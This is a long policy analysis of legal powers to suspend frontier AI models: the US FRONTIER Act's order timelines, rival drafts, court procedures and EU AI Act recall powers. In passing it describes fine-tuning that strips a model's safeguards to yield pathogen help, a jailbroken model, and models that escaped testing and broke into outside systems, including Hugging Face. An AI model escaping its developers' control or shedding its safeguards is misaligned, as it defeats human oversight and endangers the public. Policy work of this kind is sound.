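Suppose an auditor examines a hosted model that business customers can retrain. The auditor finds that a few hundred dollars of retraining removes the safeguards, after which the model gives detailed, unpublished information on how to spread a pathogen. The days in the table are counted from when the developer receives the provisional order.

| Day | What happens | What the bill requires |
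|---|---|---|
| −3 | The auditor concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Referral within 72 hours |
| −2 | The auditor alerts the Secretary, who gives the developer two days to respond. The developer adds a filter, but testers get past it | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
| 0 | The Secretary issues a provisional order. Customers may not retrain the model, and only vetted laboratories may ask it about pathogens | The order lapses by day 45 |
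| 3 | Four congressional committees have the order and the reasons for it | Notice to Congress within three days |
| 6 | The developer asks for a hearing | Request by day 10, decision by day 36 |
| 34 | The Secretary upholds the order | The provisional order now lapses on day 41, seven days after the decision |
| 40 | The Secretary issues a final order with a written finding and test results | The order lapses on day 130 |
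| 45 | The developer sues | A court schedule by day 55 |
| 70 | The developer shows that a better filter now works for ordinary users | An answer by day 84 |
| 84 | The Secretary lifts the limit on pathogen questions but keeps the ban on retraining | A written decision with reasons |
| 128 | New tests show that retraining still removes the safeguards, and the Secretary renews the order | The renewed order lapses on day 220 |
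| 175 | The developer submits a new version that meets the criteria in the order | An answer by day 189 |
| 189 | The Secretary lifts the order | Compulsory once the developer has met the criteria |

Most of the public would barely have noticed this order, because the chatbot stayed available throughout. The developer's quickest route to relief was to apply to have part of the order lifted. Such an application has a 14-day deadline, compared with 30 days for a hearing, but the bill does not put the burden of proof on the Secretary in that process or require the department to share its evidence.

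If the Secretary had not issued a final order by day 41, the provisional order would have lapsed, and the bill forbids another one against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. If the developer had never asked for a hearing, the Secretary could have issued the final order soon after day 10, and the developer could have gone to court about a month earlier.

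### Adding the periods together

The 45 and 90 days can be added, because the second period starts when the first ends. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force. Issuing it ends the provisional order and starts a new count of 90 days. Each renewal can then add up to 90 more, so the longest possible suspension with *n* renewals is

45 + 90 + 90*n* = 135 + 90*n* days.

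| Number of renewals | Longest total suspension |
|---|---|
| None | 135 days |
| 1 | 225 days |
| 2 | 315 days |
| 3 | 405 days, more than a year |
| 7 | 765 days, more than two years |
| 15 | 1,485 days, slightly longer than a presidential term |

A developer can shorten the first period a little. If it asks for a hearing on the day it receives the order, the Secretary must decide by day 30 and the provisional order lapses by day 37.

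Fifteen renewals would take fifteen findings. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan's office says each finding must be "fresh", and the bill requires a "new finding" based on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The Secretary must therefore look at the facts again at each renewal, but they need not have changed. If a model could help spread a pathogen in March and its developer has changed nothing by June, the Secretary can make the same finding again.

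The department must test for the danger again before each renewal only if it has published methods for doing so. Otherwise, the Secretary could renew the order with little more than the old statement and a new date. The emergency section doesn't require the department to publish any methods, so a Secretary who never does avoids the technical assessment altogether. An amendment requiring current tests for every renewal would be a simple way to close this gap.

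The tests matter because a suspended model produces little other evidence. Nobody can misuse it, so months without an incident don't show that it is safe. Meanwhile, software companies may patch the flaws it could exploit, or several rivals may release models with the same ability. A finding that ignored such changes would not really rest on the facts as they exist, and a developer could argue this in court.

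Developers have fewer protections against a renewal than against the first order. The developer gets no new hearing, so the Secretary does not have to carry the burden of proof again. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, but after refusing one application, the Secretary can dismiss the next without much consideration unless it rests on new facts. In practice, the developer has to prove that its model is safe. The developer can also sue over each renewal, though a court might take longer than 90 days to rule.

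Congress receives a copy of every renewal and a report twice a year, but it does not vote. As with national emergencies, the official who wants to keep the order decides whether to renew it. The written reasons and the lawsuits make this better than an annual notice in the Federal Register, but they may not be enough after a year or so.

The ban on repeated provisional orders also has a gap, because it covers only the same or substantially similar activity. A Secretary who had suspended a model's public release could let that order lapse and then suspend its internal use on the same facts for another 45 days.

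### Penalties

Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. As under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that earned more than $3.65 billion a year from the model would lose more by obeying than by paying for a single continuing violation. The FRONTIER Act adds a stronger deterrent, which is that anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison.

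The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce an order, and the court would have to do so without requiring the usual proof that the violation would cause irreparable harm. The developer could not argue in that case that a final order was invalid, so it would have to obey the order and challenge it in a separate case.

### The only federal route

The bill makes its emergency section the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would count as permission unless it expressly mentioned the section. A developer could sue over any unauthorised action and ask a judge to block it. The clause also covers any action that has the effect of limiting a model, so officials could not avoid it by cutting off a company's chips.

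Whether the clause would have stopped the June order depends on why the government issued it. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. It did not mention 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so government lawyers could have called the order an ordinary export control unrelated to the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would have pointed to statements by officials such as David Sacks, who compared the jailbroken model to a cyberweapon. The clause applies if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for an order, so Anthropic would have had a reasonable case. It could at least have made that case to a judge, which export law largely prevents.

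Under the clause, a president who believed that a model could kill thousands of people would have to use the FRONTIER Act, with its deadlines and hearings, while one with a weaker reason, such as a risk of foreign spying, could still use export controls with no end date. This would give officials an incentive to play down the danger in writing. Congress could remove that incentive by making the section the only way to suspend a domestic developer's model over any dangerous capability.

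Informal pressure is harder to deal with. The clause covers actions that place conditions on a model's release, which might include a request that a company is afraid to refuse. The Center for American Progress argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the administration punishes companies that decline to take part. But a company that limits its release because it fears the White House is unlikely to sue it.

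Parshall worries about how agencies would work together in a real attack, which the bill does not explain. If a model escaped, CISA would handle the defence, the FBI would investigate, and the Pentagon might join in, but only the Commerce Department could act against the model. Read literally, the clause might even stop the FBI from seizing a developer's servers to prevent an attack. But the clause protects only developers, so the government could still act against thieves running a stolen copy.

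The clause also fits badly with the AI Kill Switch Act. A Secretary of Homeland Security who shut down a model after an incident would usually do so to prevent another, and the risk of another could count as an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention the FRONTIER Act, so if Congress passed both as they stand, a developer could argue that Homeland Security's orders were unenforceable.

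### Supporters, critics and progress in Congress

The bill's reception was unusually warm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the June draft "net-negative as written" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), because it would have overridden so many state laws. *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, quotes him calling the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he said it had flaws and would be hard to pass. It also quotes the Alliance for a Better Future praising the emergency power in particular. A congressional office can be expected to pick favorable quotations, but several of those quoted also asked for changes.

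Some safety advocates think the emergency power comes too late in a model's life. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) credits the bill with a way to halt deployment. But it objects that AI companies would still decide whether to release a risky model, based on their own weighing of costs and benefits. The government would have to respond after the release, when customers already depended on the model.

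ARI also objects that the bill would block new state laws on audits and incident reports immediately, while the federal system of auditors would take years to set up. In the meantime, those state laws might have produced warnings of emergencies. The bill also omits the whistleblower protection that the June draft had included, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a dangerous model to the Under Secretary.

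The office that would advise the Secretary looks weak. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only one line in the bill's definitions creates the new Under Secretary. The Secretary would appoint this official without the Senate's consent, which every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and allowed it to pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. The July bill drops both provisions and does not mention the centre.

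The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but can ignore the advice. The Secretary also chooses the Under Secretary, who would therefore put up little resistance if the Secretary wanted to shut down a model for bad reasons. Requiring Senate confirmation of the Under Secretary would help with this. Even a Secretary with good reasons to act might have nobody to run the tests, and only a budget would solve that problem.

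The sponsors present the bill mainly as a system of transparency and audits. None of the six mentions the power to suspend a model in the statements Jay Obernolte's office published in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, compared the situation to "a four-alarm fire" and called the bill imperfect but able to pass.

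LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. As of September 2026, the page listed no further action or amendments. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

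## Drafts from the Senate, Anthropic, Microsoft and California: who should decide

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would suspend a model first and a judge would review the order later. Other proposals from 2026 differ on who should decide. OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer, while Microsoft and a group of senators would give it to officials. Anthropic would require the government to persuade a judge first, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let officials act alone for three days.

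### Leaving it to developers or officials

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

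In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that this requirement would constrain developers least when the testers were busiest. Developers would still be liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit could not reverse the harm from a biological attack. Khan suggests that if CAISI misses a deadline, it should get a limited extension and the developer should not get automatic permission.

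In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill in the Senate. They had published no text, so the known terms come from people who described the talks to Reuters. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how far the power would go.

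The duty of care could matter as much as the power to block. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the Secretary of Commerce ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps. Developers would have to produce evidence of safety, whereas most emergency powers require the government to produce evidence of danger. If the final bill let the Secretary block any model whose developer gave inadequate proof, the power would work more like a licence than an emergency order.

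The senators seemed close to introducing the bill in mid-September, but talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress on 8 December to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) describes a power to halt the release of any frontier model the government deems too dangerous. *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) reports that officials could also delay a release. Smith did not draft the law, so Congress would still have to set the standard of evidence, the time limit and the right of appeal.

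Smith would also ban private companies from building AI to break encryption, and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. Standing bans like these reduce the need for emergency orders, because an official only has to show that a company broke the ban.

Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from government testing to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. This is a serious gap because an emergency power is most useful before a model's weights are public.

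### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. Its trigger is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

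According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to petition the federal district court in Washington for an order rather than issue one itself. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the department would have to prove a detailed case of its own, separate from anything the developer's independent evaluators had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

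Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The trigger partly addresses this, since a judge who has found an imminent risk of 50 deaths already knows what harm inaction might do. But if the chance of disaster is 2%, a judge whose instructions mention only the harm of a shutdown could easily refuse to order one.

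It is less clear whether the draft would have stopped the June order. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that it "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If Cimino is right, the Commerce Department could apparently send another letter like Lutnick's without asking a judge. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause has gaps, but it does bind the Commerce Department.

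### ARI's 72 hours

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a "residual emergency authority" for dangers that the ordinary safety standards did not anticipate. Senior officials in offices named by the statute could halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall a model already in service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

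Under ARI's proposal, the court could uphold the order only on "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, that phrase usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which can be less than is needed to show that the conclusion is more likely than not. A judge would therefore probably be easier to persuade under ARI's proposal than under Anthropic's.

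ARI expects officials to use the emergency power rarely, because developers would have to state in advance when they would stop. If the government and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt further work until they settled the dispute. These halts could stop more models than the emergency power would, and ARI does not apply the 72-hour limit to them. ARI also does not bar a second emergency order on the same facts. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but that is too long to protect a company from repeated three-day orders.

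| Proposal | Who can stop a model | Trigger | Measures | Evidence | Duration and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The developer | None | Recommended safeguards | Government evaluation, which does not bind the developer | None |
| Senate negotiators | Officials | A model judged unsafe | Blocking a release | Undecided | Challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Blocking release or use | The department's own case, judged without deference | Depends on the court's order |
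| Microsoft | Officials | A model deemed too dangerous | Halting or delaying a release | For Congress to write | For Congress to write |
| ARI | A senior official, then a judge | Present or imminent severe harm | Halt, recall or specific safeguards | Substantial evidence | 72 hours, then a court ruling, with ordinary appeals |

### How a court halts a product

A regulator that must go to court first does not always have to wait for a trial. Cimino compared the procedure Anthropic wants to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal court to stop a practice that could kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement could end the danger. The judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer, but such an order lasts at most five days.

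The general rules for federal courts are similar, and they would apply to an AI case unless the statute said otherwise:

| Stage | Typical time | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Hours to a few days | File a petition with sworn evidence of specific facts |
| Temporary restraining order without notice | Same day or the next | Show that immediate, irreparable harm would occur before the company could be heard, and explain why it should not get notice |
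| Company's request to lift the order | On two days' notice, or less if the judge allows | Defend the order |
| Preliminary injunction | Within 14 days, or 28 if the judge extends the first order | Show that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely without an order, and that an order is fair and in the public interest |
| Final judgment | Months or years | Prove its case on the full evidence |

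In an ordinary civil case, the government has to show that the facts the statute requires are probably true. Under Anthropic's draft the required fact is a risk, so the government would not have to prove that a disaster was more likely than not. A judge convinced that a model created a 5% chance of a deadly attack could grant the order, although another judge might think 5% too low to count.

Hearing only one side is risky when the evidence is technical. A judge who saw only Amazon's report in June would not have learned that weaker models could write the same exploit. Secrecy is useful against someone who might hide assets or destroy evidence. A large developer is unlikely to do either within an hour, so the judge could usually hear its engineers before ruling.

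### How much time a judge would cost

In June officials took about a day to act on Amazon's warning, and a court can be nearly as quick. In March 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day and a preliminary injunction 17 days later. Warren thought that mistakenly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information. A court order against one AI developer would be similarly weak if others could release the same capability.

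Mowshowitz argues that officials must be able to take a model down before arguing the case, because a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He notes that the workplace law nearly allows this already, since a judge can act without hearing from the employer. The two approaches may therefore differ by only a day in practice, if a judge is available and the government has its evidence ready.

Whether that day matters depends on the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs $20 million a day, half of all orders are mistaken, and a mistaken order lasts ten days if a judge reviews it only afterwards. If the judge would catch every mistake, asking the judge first saves an average of $100 million per case. If the disaster would cost $18 billion, the extra day is worth it as long as the chance of disaster during that day is below about 0.56%, or one in 180. If only one order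 in ten is mistaken, the limit falls to about 0.11%, or one in 900.

A capability with a 10% chance of causing disaster in a year carries a risk of about 0.03% a day, so the official should ask a judge first even if few orders are mistaken. The risk from an attack already under way could easily exceed both limits. A law could therefore let officials act alone when harm has begun or is likely within days, and require a judge's approval for everything else.

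### What judges do well and badly

The best argument for letting a judge decide is independence. Federal judges keep their jobs when they rule against the president, and they cannot offer to lift an order in exchange for unrelated concessions. They also have to see evidence, and Lutnick's letter contained none. Anthropic has a particular reason to want a judge to decide, since a federal judge has found that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was retaliation.

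Judges differed in the same dispute. MeriTalk reports that a panel of the appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions. Anthropic's draft would send every petition to the district court in Washington, whose decisions are appealed to that same court.

A judge also sees only the cases that the government brings. Requiring a judge's prior approval would protect a company that the White House dislikes, but would do nothing about a dangerous model whose developer is on good terms with the president. The workplace law partly addresses this by letting an employee at risk sue a Secretary of Labor who arbitrarily fails to seek an order. An AI law could give a similar right to an evaluator who had reported an imminent risk.

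Judges' lack of technical knowledge is a greater problem than speed. They decide hard scientific questions in patent cases, but they have months and hear experts from both sides. On the first day of an AI emergency, a judge would depend heavily on a sworn statement from government testers. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge could not give that statement special weight, even though there is no agreed way to test for most of these dangers. It would be better to let the judge defer to the testers on what the model did, but not on whether that justifies a shutdown.

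Courts already have ways to handle secret evidence. In the *Progressive* case the government filed classified statements under seal, and in *Global Relief* the appeals court allowed the Treasury to rely on classified evidence that the charity never saw. A special court also approves intelligence wiretaps in secret, and in an emergency the Attorney General can start a wiretap first and apply to the court within seven days. But that court normally hears only the government and has approved nearly every application, so a secret hearing may offer a developer little protection unless its lawyers have security clearances.

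### Whether California could act on its own

California already has a frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can seek fines, but the law gives no official the power to halt a model. A state attorney general could still ask a state court to stop an AI service as a public nuisance, though nobody knows whether that would work.

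Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. There is a reasonable case for a single national decision, because a California judge who shut down a hosted model would shut it down for everyone. But letting state courts suspend models also provides a backup if federal officials fail to act. After the criticism, Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite this part of the draft and that states should keep an important role in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model.

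Cimino defended the draft's thresholds by pointing out that they come from California law, but they have a different purpose there. SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the disasters that developers must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when a judge may stop one. A threshold reasonable for planning can be too high for stopping a model. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, caused no reported loss near $1 billion. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

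### Companies drafting limits on their own regulator

Hashim thinks the draft shows Anthropic's business interests winning over its safety concerns. The timing partly supports this view. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. Two days later the government shut down Anthropic's models, and by October the company wanted a judge to decide. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft was consistent with the June proposal.

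Other parts of the draft are harder to explain as protection against abuse. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay the evaluators who assess them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

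Cimino replied that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's ideas as legislative text, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding, but that the bar for using it "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Khan, writing about OpenAI's blueprint, considers some industry input unavoidable because the companies employ most of the experts. Khan mainly wants a public body to have the final say over the content of the rules.

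It seems fairer to judge each provision on its merits than by who wrote it. ARI, which has no model to protect, also wants a court to rule within days, so asking for court review is not in itself self-serving. Companies also don't always ask for weak regulators. Microsoft wants a broader power than Anthropic does, although it also sells other developers' models and would lose less if the government halted any one of them.

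Influencing the negotiations may matter more than writing a draft. According to Newsquawk (2026), sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. That would be a remarkable amount of influence for one company, but the report does not make clear whether Anthropic wanted a weaker or stronger bill.

Anthropic could have avoided some of the suspicion by publishing its draft, as OpenAI and ARI did with their proposals. Congressional offices received the text privately, and critics such as Bullock and Calvin could not respond publicly until someone leaked it.

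## The European Union's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The power comes from the AI Act of 2024, which treats AI largely as a product that must meet safety rules. A regulator under such a law usually looks for a broken rule and hears the company before acting, but a less noticed regulation of July 2026 lets the Commission act first in urgent cases.

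### National authorities and AI systems

The AI Act separates AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, from the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Member states police most of the systems. Under Article 79, a national authority that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

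If the company does too little, the authority takes "provisional measures", which can include a ban in its own country. They are provisional because other member states and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. If there is an objection, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide under Article 81. For practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, the deadline is 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

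A disputed ban could take about seven months to cover the whole EU, not counting the evaluation, though it applies meanwhile in the country that first imposed it. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous.

So far national authorities have few rules to enforce, mainly the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*) and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. Many countries are also late in setting up enforcement. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

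Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. Companies have had those duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

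### From an alert to a recall

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

A case can start with a "qualified alert" from a panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows that an alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, or at least 31 experts. That is a lot of people to persuade in an emergency, but the Commission can also open a case without an alert. The Commission has no deadline for responding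 when it receives one.

The Commission can then demand documents and information under Article 91, by a date it chooses, and can fine a company for misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of national representatives. The testers can ask for the source code and the weights, and can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what they tried.

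Article 93 contains the measures themselves. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- take steps to comply with certain basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Read literally, the strongest measure has fewer conditions than the second measure, which is the only one that requires an evaluation. A court would probably still want good evidence for a recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A company that refuses a "request" can be fined, so the word is milder than its effect.

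Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk promises to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Anthropic also made promises in order to get its models back in June, but under Article 93 it would have a formal decision that it could show to a court.

### What it means to recall a model

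The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the definitions seem to work for models too. Withdrawal stops the company from supplying the product to anyone new, and recall takes it back from existing customers or disables it.

A company could withdraw or recall a hosted model within hours, but a recall would be much more disruptive because existing customers would also lose the model. Neither measure would affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

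All these measures concern the EU market, so a company could block European users and keep serving everyone else. That would spare the rest of the world a shutdown like the one in June, but a criminal outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

### Hearings, fines and courts

A company normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the Commission imposes a measure. The Act takes this rule, and its exception for urgent cases, from an EU regulation on product safety checks. If the Commission uses the exception to act first, it must then provide the equivalent of a post-deprivation hearing, letting the company comment as soon as possible and promptly reviewing the measure.

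Fines follow a separate procedure, in which the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The draft rules allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The company can see the documents behind the findings, although only its outside lawyers and experts can see some confidential material.

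*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% is about 11 days' revenue. If a fifth of that revenue comes from the EU, the maximum fine equals about 55 days of EU sales. A company facing a longer withdrawal could therefore lose less by paying the fine than by complying, if the Commission fined it only once. The threat of a fine may be enough to enforce a short suspension but looks weak for a permanent recall.

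A company has about two months to challenge a decision before the EU's General Court. The decision stays in force unless the court's president suspends it, and to get a suspension the company must show serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue alone rarely qualifies. A final judgment often takes more than a year. The EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### Acting before the full procedure

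The AI Act does not mention interim measures, but the European Commission can now order them under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). These procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 5(3) of the regulation allows urgent measures where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the AI Act protects. The Commission can keep a model off the market on a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on first examination the company seems to have broken the Act.

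This is close to an emergency order with an agency-determined trigger. It differs from the US proposals in requiring an apparent breach as well as a danger. A dangerous model will often involve a breach, because its provider has a duty to reduce systemic risks. The requirement could matter if a company had met all its duties and someone then discovered a dangerous ability that nobody could have foreseen. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93 instead, which allows a recall without a breach.

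A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself this power without authority. Parliament and the member states' governments, which wrote the Act, asked the Commission only for detailed rules on evaluations and fines. The Commission's best answer is a competition case, *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). The competition rules of the time did not mention interim measures either, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because it could not do its job properly without them. The Commission could also point out that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the new rule mostly settles the timing.

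The more serious fault is that Article 5(3) has no time limit. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains a similar power but requires each interim measure to last for a "specified period", which the Commission may renew. In *Camera Care* the court insisted that interim measures be temporary and go no further than the situation requires, so a court might annul an open-ended order, but the company would have to wait for that ruling.

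Another oddity is that Article 5(3) lets the Commission order these measures "before opening proceedings" for a fine. Read literally, it would not apply if an urgent danger appeared after proceedings had opened.

### How the Commission has used its powers

By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only the first of these powers, the request for information. It sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

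The most important inquiry concerns models that escaped from tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic over a model that got into outside organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. According to the public record, officials were still asking questions three months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

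The Commission has at least mentioned the stronger measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". This may have made the companies more cooperative, but there is no public evidence either way.

The investigation may also show whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This is hard to reconcile with what the Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026), which is that a provider's duties on systemic risk start with the model's main training run. One possible answer is that the exemption ends when a model under test breaks into somebody else's computers, because the activity is then no longer just a test.

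Even if the duties apply that early, the remedies may be unsuitable. The Commission could not have withdrawn or recalled OpenAI's unreleased research model after the Hugging Face intrusion, though it could have acted against GPT-5.6 Sol if the company was selling that model in Europe. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut one model down and is using another. He suggests restricting internet access until the company fixes its safety problems, which would be more useful here than a recall.

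### The Digital Services Act's crisis mechanism

The Digital Services Act is the one EU digital law with a crisis power. Article 36 applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. The Commission can then require very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. This power would cover an AI service only if the Commission had designated it as one of those platforms or search engines.

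Negotiators added the mechanism in the closed final talks of spring 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Commission's original 2020 proposal had only voluntary crisis protocols. That April, digital rights groups including EDRi and Access Now objected that the draft would let the Commission declare an EU-wide emergency by itself, on a vague definition and with no time limit. They feared that the Commission could then influence what people were allowed to read and write during a war.

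The final text addresses much of this. The Commission can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. The measures must be strictly necessary and may last at most three months. The platform chooses which measures to take. The Commission must publish its decision and report to the European Parliament. It can extend the measures by up to three months if the board recommends it. The total limit therefore seems to be six months, but the text does not expressly forbid a further extension or a new decision about the same crisis.

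| Power | Trigger | Who must agree | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National measure, AI Act Article 79 | A risky AI system that breaks the Act's rules | Nobody at first; other states and the Commission may object | The national authority sets it |
| Commission measure, AI Act Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | Nobody | None |
| Interim measure under the 2026 rules | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Nobody | None |
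| Crisis decision, Digital Services Act Article 36 | Serious threat to public security or health | Board of national regulators | Three months, plus up to three more |

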